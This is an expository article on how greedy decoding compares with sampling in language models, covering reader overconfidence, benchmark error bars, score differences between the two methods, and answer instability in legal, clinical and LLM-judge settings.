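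Greedy decoding may reduce overconfidence among readers who ask a question only once. Suppose a reader gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. In the calibrated painter example, the greedy answer is right 40% of the time and a sampled answer 34.5% of the time, so the reader is overconfident by 40 percentage points with greedy decoding and 45.5 with sampling. If a model's greedy answers are right less often than its sampled ones, greedy decoding increases overconfidence instead.

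With deterministic decoding, asking again no longer reveals that the model is split between answers. Two sampled answers to the painter question usually disagree, while two greedy answers hardly ever do. Two archivists who separately ask a greedy model the same question and both get "Lyon" may think they have independent confirmation, although the second answer was almost certain to match the first. How much harm this causes depends on how often people ask again or compare answers, which neither of the reader studies measured.

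This problem can also arise without greedy decoding, whenever repeated answers look independent but aren't. A service could sample an answer once, store it and show it to everyone who asks the same question, and readers would see the same misleading agreement. A fixed random seed can have the same effect.

Readers can still choose a wrong answer when they are shown the disagreement between answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 16 people began with the right answer and then read two wrong passages and one right one. Eleven of them switched to the wrong answer. Random samples can also agree on an error, and asking again is then as falsely reassuring as it is at temperature zero.

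A common defense of deterministic decoding is that engineers and auditors need to reproduce results. An engineer can diagnose a program's failure faster if it recurs under the same conditions. This is a good reason to make runs repeatable, but repeatability doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. It also doesn't require greedy decoding, since a saved seed makes sampled runs repeatable too.

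Many companies can't get exact repeatability anyway, because they use models on someone else's servers. tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) recommends that they request a specific version of the model, since a general name such as "latest" may later point to a different one, and that they record enough information at the time of an incident to investigate it later. An auditor can examine that record whatever the temperature was, and it could include twenty samples as easily as one answer.

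A more effective reply is that a service can show a confidence estimate beside a fixed answer. It could display the greedy "Lyon" every time and add that only 8 of 20 background samples agreed. If it saved the samples or their seeds, the estimate would be repeatable too. A greedy answer with suitable hedging would score high on the faithfulness measure, so determinism does not prevent a service from being open about uncertainty.

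The alternative is to withhold doubtful answers, but this can also remove many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. If the model hedges instead, readers keep those answers and know which ones to check.

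Some product designers may object that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful details, such as one date or one line of code. A program that flagged only the birthplace in a 200-word biography would leave the rest easy to read. This works only if the model hedges the right details, and tests so far suggest that it often wouldn't without help from samples.

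A displayed estimate also has to be accurate. Models' stated confidence was often much too high on SimpleQA, and if every sample repeats the same wrong answer, a note that 20 of 20 samples agreed would add to readers' false confidence.

Readers who receive an accurate warning may still need another source to find the right answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who checked claims using a model's explanations relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong. Showing people explanations for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

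## What one deterministic run hides in a test of a model

Researchers usually test a language model by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions and reporting the share it answers correctly. Most ask each question only once. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the large amount of computation needed to generate and grade answers. With one answer per question, temperature zero seems like the fair choice because another laboratory repeating the test should get the same score, apart from rounding effects.

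The score from one deterministic run doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different answer to each question. If greedy decoding returns the answer the model samples most often, a question it gets right in 51% of samples counts as much as one it gets right in 99%. A score of 70% could come from a model that reliably answers 70% of the questions correctly or from one that is nearly undecided on most of them.

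### Two kinds of chance in a test score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The score on question i is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get by answering that question many times, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. For n independent questions, the variance of the average score is

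(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ_i²] is the variance due to chance within a question, averaged over the questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the usual basis for error bars. Averaging K samples per question divides E[σ_i²] by K and leaves Var(x) unchanged.

Setting the temperature to zero also eliminates random variation in a model's answers to the same question, without extra computation. But Miller advises, "Don't touch the thermostat!", because lowering the temperature can turn that variation into larger differences between questions, which resampling the answers cannot reduce.

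His example is a true-or-false test in which the chance of a correct sample is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12. The variance within a question with chance x is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across the questions. Greedy decoding is right whenever x is above one half and wrong whenever it is below, so every x becomes 1 or 0, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The last column of the table applies these figures to a test with 300 questions.

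| Method | Between questions | Within questions | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2.9 points |
| Greedy | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 2.9 points |
| Average of 2 samples | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2.4 points |
| Average of 4 samples | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 2.0 points |
| Average of K samples | 1/12 | 1/(6K) | 1/12 + 1/(6K) | approaches 1.7 points |

Greedy decoding is no more precise here than a single random sample, and the same is true on any test that scores each question 0 or 1. If the average score is m, the total variance per question is m(1 − m) for any decoding method, so greedy decoding can shrink the error bar only by changing the average.

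Miller's other example shows such a change. If the chance of a correct sample is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, sampling is right two-thirds of the time and greedy decoding three-quarters of the time. Greedy decoding lowers the total variance slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but it also raises the expected score eight percentage points above the one the tester set out to measure. Averaging two samples per question would lower the variance to 0.13 without changing the expected score.

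Repeating a greedy test can therefore mislead the tester. In the 300-question example, scores from repeated runs at temperature 1 would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while greedy runs would all give the same score. That agreement doesn't make the greedy score a better guide to how the model would do on 300 new questions.

Miller makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the lower temperature. If a company's product will use greedy decoding, the greedy score is the relevant one. When the answer is a single token, he also recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which requires no sampling. In the true-or-false example, this cuts the variance to 1/12.

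### How greedy and sampled scores differ

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 runs at temperature 1 on seven standard tests. The table shows greedy scores followed by sampled averages for four models on three of these tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains 164 programming problems, and Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

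| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 80.1 / 75.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 23.5 / 18.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 12.5 / 12.6 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simpler, open-ended requests, where sampling did better for six of seven models. The choice of method can also change which model ranks higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 was 0.2 points ahead of Llama 3 with greedy decoding and 2.3 points behind with sampling.

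Scores varied most in programming. The best and worst of 128 HumanEval runs by a nine-billion-parameter Yi model were 27.5 points apart. That gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation of 4.9 points is a fairer measure. Sampling alone can't explain a standard deviation that high, because independent samples with an average score of 36% on 164 problems could produce at most 3.8 points. Something must have affected many answers in a run together, such as a shared random seed or a difference in the test setup.

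An example from Song and colleagues shows how a greedy score can overstate a model's ability. A boy's karate course costs $60 for ten classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if it works out at more than $10 per class he attends. He can miss at most four classes, because $60 pays for six at $10 each. Qwen2's greedy answer was four, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. Song and colleagues present this as evidence that sampling can harm reasoning. But in the greedy solution, the model calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes, which gives the right number only by coincidence. A greedy test gives the model full credit for this problem, while the sampled average would give it 0.11, which is closer to its actual ability to solve the problem.

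### The case against deterministic testing

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism should not be the default for testing or using language models. It responds to Thinking Machines' work on making greedy output exactly repeatable, and it distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means individual outputs may differ but their frequencies stay the same across seeds, hardware and server loads. Semantic stability means the wording may change but the meaning or the result of the task does not.

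A service that samples the painter question could have distributional reproducibility without the other two if it consistently answered Lyon 40% of the time, Nice 35% and Lille 25%. A sampled test also needs this kind of stability, so that two laboratories would record different answers but get the same average score within their error bars.

The paper reports experiments on rewritten questions, learning from examples, following instructions and reasoning. Each compares one greedy answer with several samples drawn at a temperature of about 0.7. The table gives typical results.

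| Task | One greedy answer | Several samples | How the samples produced a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten classification questions, GPT-4o | kept 75–84% of original accuracy | kept 87–93% | majority vote of 10 |
| Sentiment and sarcasm, ten open models | baseline | best gains of 5 to 18 points | majority vote, usually of 8 to 32 |
| Summaries with detailed instructions, Llama 3 | 48% met all requirements | 64% | best of 8 |
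| Reasoning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% correct | 82% | correct if any of 16 was correct |

In the first experiment, the researchers paraphrased or otherwise altered questions from GLUE, an older set of language tests, without changing the right answers. Accuracy fell with both decoding methods. The altered questions caused the drop, and a tester using only greedy decoding would find it by including them. The effect of wording also depends on the model. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between answers to differently worded prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two weaker models, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, scored 0.39 and 0.05 in one setting, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.95 in a more complex one.

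The sentiment and sarcasm experiment is about "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. Each prompt gave the model four or eight labeled examples and a new review or comment to label. Joshi and colleagues found that voting raised accuracy by up to 15 points on sentiment and 18 on sarcasm for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only by 5 and 10 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They conclude that greedy decoding hides abilities the models already have.

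Gains this large are surprising for such short answers, because a large vote gives the same result as greedy decoding when a label is a single token. Voting could help only if the model wrote longer answers. The paper also labels its graph of accuracy against the number of samples a "placeholder", so these figures need confirmation.

For the summaries, a program chose the best of eight using the same scores that determined success, including a comparison with a human-written summary, which an ordinary user would not have. Choosing this way can make a poor sampler look good. If each sample had a 12% chance of meeting all the requirements, at least one of eight would do so 64% of the time. The reported gains are also inconsistent. The largest is given as 10 to 13 points in the text, but the table of results shows 16 for Llama 3 and 19 for the largest Mixtral model. The smallest gain in the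 table is 5 points, for Phi-2.

The reasoning experiment gives several samples an even bigger advantage, because one correct answer among 16 counts as success. One of its three question sets has only yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing at random would almost always succeed. Joshi and colleagues also include a table in which at least one sample was correct on 31% of the problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill got wrong with greedy decoding, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Mixtral. The table's caption describes these values as "simulated", so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

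Song and colleagues isolated the effect of determinism by keeping the prompts the same and comparing the score of one greedy answer with the average score of single samples. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. The gains in *Stochastic CHAOS* therefore depend on drawing more samples and on how the researchers combined or selected them. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues more convincingly that one greedy answer can't show whether a success or a failure was typical. The karate problem is a real example of what the paper calls a "brittle success", in which the greedy answer is right but fewer than 30% of the samples are.

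Single runs also understate rare failures. If a model responds unacceptably to some request 1% of the time, a greedy test will usually miss the failure, but a service that samples answers for thousands of users will produce it. Joshi and colleagues make this argument for safety tests, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that whether a model refuses a request can depend on the random seed and the temperature. It is reasonable for safety tests to count a single bad response among many, because one may be enough to cause harm.

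Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic runs are indispensable for debugging and for regression testing, which checks that a change to a program hasn't broken anything. Suppose an engineer changes the software that supplies a model with documents, and 12 of 500 test answers change. If the system is fully deterministic, the engineer knows that the new software caused all 12 changes and can examine each one. With sampling, many answers would have changed anyway. But new documents can change an answer just because the model was almost evenly split between alternatives, so the 12 changes alone don't show whether the software got better or worse.

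### Verdicts that change from run to run

In some fields, such as law, the individual answer matters more than the average score. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They summarized the facts and both sides' arguments and asked three models which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

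A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models weighed the arguments. An accuracy score would show little of this inconsistency, because a change from right to wrong on one question can cancel a change from wrong to right on another. GPT-4o agreed with the courts 53.9% of the time overall.

The companies don't disclose enough to show why these answers varied at temperature zero, though rounding is a likely cause. If so, the figures probably understate how many cases were close, since a model could split 60/40 between the parties and still name the same winner in all 20 greedy runs. Only 24 questions produced mixed verdicts from all three models, about twice as many as chance would predict, so most of the instability was specific to one or two models. OpenAI's o1, which always sampled at temperature 1, gave mixed verdicts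 on 14 of 50 questions, a smaller share than GPT-4o's at temperature zero.

A test can also record the same result when a model acts differently from run to run. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that order tests, medication and referrals in a simulated patient record system. They ran each of 50 tasks from an existing benchmark five times. The benchmark normally scores one attempt at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.7, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 it entered a different code, value or dose. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark still scored all five runs the same, nearly always as fails.

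The researchers also ran the tasks at a temperature of 0.05, where the Llama model's orders differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks in which it placed any. They didn't use zero because greedy runs on their computer were identical. But when they sent the computer other requests at the same time, 4 of 12 greedy checks produced more than one text. The study used two small, compressed models, and neither passed a task in all five runs while changing what it ordered. It is therefore evidence that weak agents fail in varying ways, but it doesn't show whether capable agents also vary when they succeed.

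More capable models can be very consistent even when sampled. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical case to 12 models ten times at temperature 1. For 11 of them, the median entropy of the decisions was zero, so all ten answers agreed in at least half the cases. The median for a panel of physicians was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. One run would have represented most of these models well, but even ten would not have shown that doctors disagreed. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that the two were independent in small models answering clinical questions, and recommends measuring both.

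The grader may vary too, because researchers often use one language model to judge another's answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often such judges reversed their verdicts in repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the reversal rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions. The paper recommends repeated trials and panels of several judges even at temperature 0.

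Greedy decoding can make a judge model's verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. A judge that picks answer A 55% of the time when sampled may pick it every time with greedy decoding, and the test then records a narrow preference as a clear win. Averaging repeated verdicts at temperature 1 would preserve the margin.

### How to report repeated runs

Some commercial models no longer accept a temperature of zero, so anyone testing them has to sample. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of models for Arabic, describes a typical current approach. The developers ran each of their models three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed, and reported the average and the standard deviation. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation, an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

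Three runs are enough to reveal a large spread but too few to measure it well, since a standard deviation from three results can easily be off by half. *Jais 3* also used greedy decoding for the models that graded the answers. This prevents the graders from adding random variation, but if a grader consistently misjudges some kind of answer, all three runs will contain the same error and the standard deviation won't show it.

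Repeating a test can reveal problems that one run would miss. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and ran the whole test three times with the same configuration. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5. The main text uses the first round, which was the lowest of the three for five of the six models. If the rounds differed only by chance, this would happen about 2% of the time, so something other than the models' sampling may have changed after the first round.

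Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The standard error calculation should group questions about the same passage, because a model's results on them tend to be correlated. In his data, ignoring this made some standard errors three times too small. To compare two models, he advises calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so this removes some of the variation that both scores share.

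He suggests taking more samples per question until the remaining random variation within questions is small compared with the differences between them. In the true-or-false example, two samples per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Adding new questions reduces the error more, if the tester can get them. Asking 1,200 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while asking 300 questions four times each gives 2.0 points for the same number of answers.

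Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend comparing what an agent did in each run as well as whether it passed. They warn against relying on the share of tasks in which any run differed, because that share rises with the number of runs. If an agent departs from its usual order of actions in 10% of runs, always in the same way, five runs will show a difference 41% of the time and ten runs 65%. The share of pairs of runs that differ would average 18% in both cases, so researchers can compare it directly across studies with different numbers of runs.
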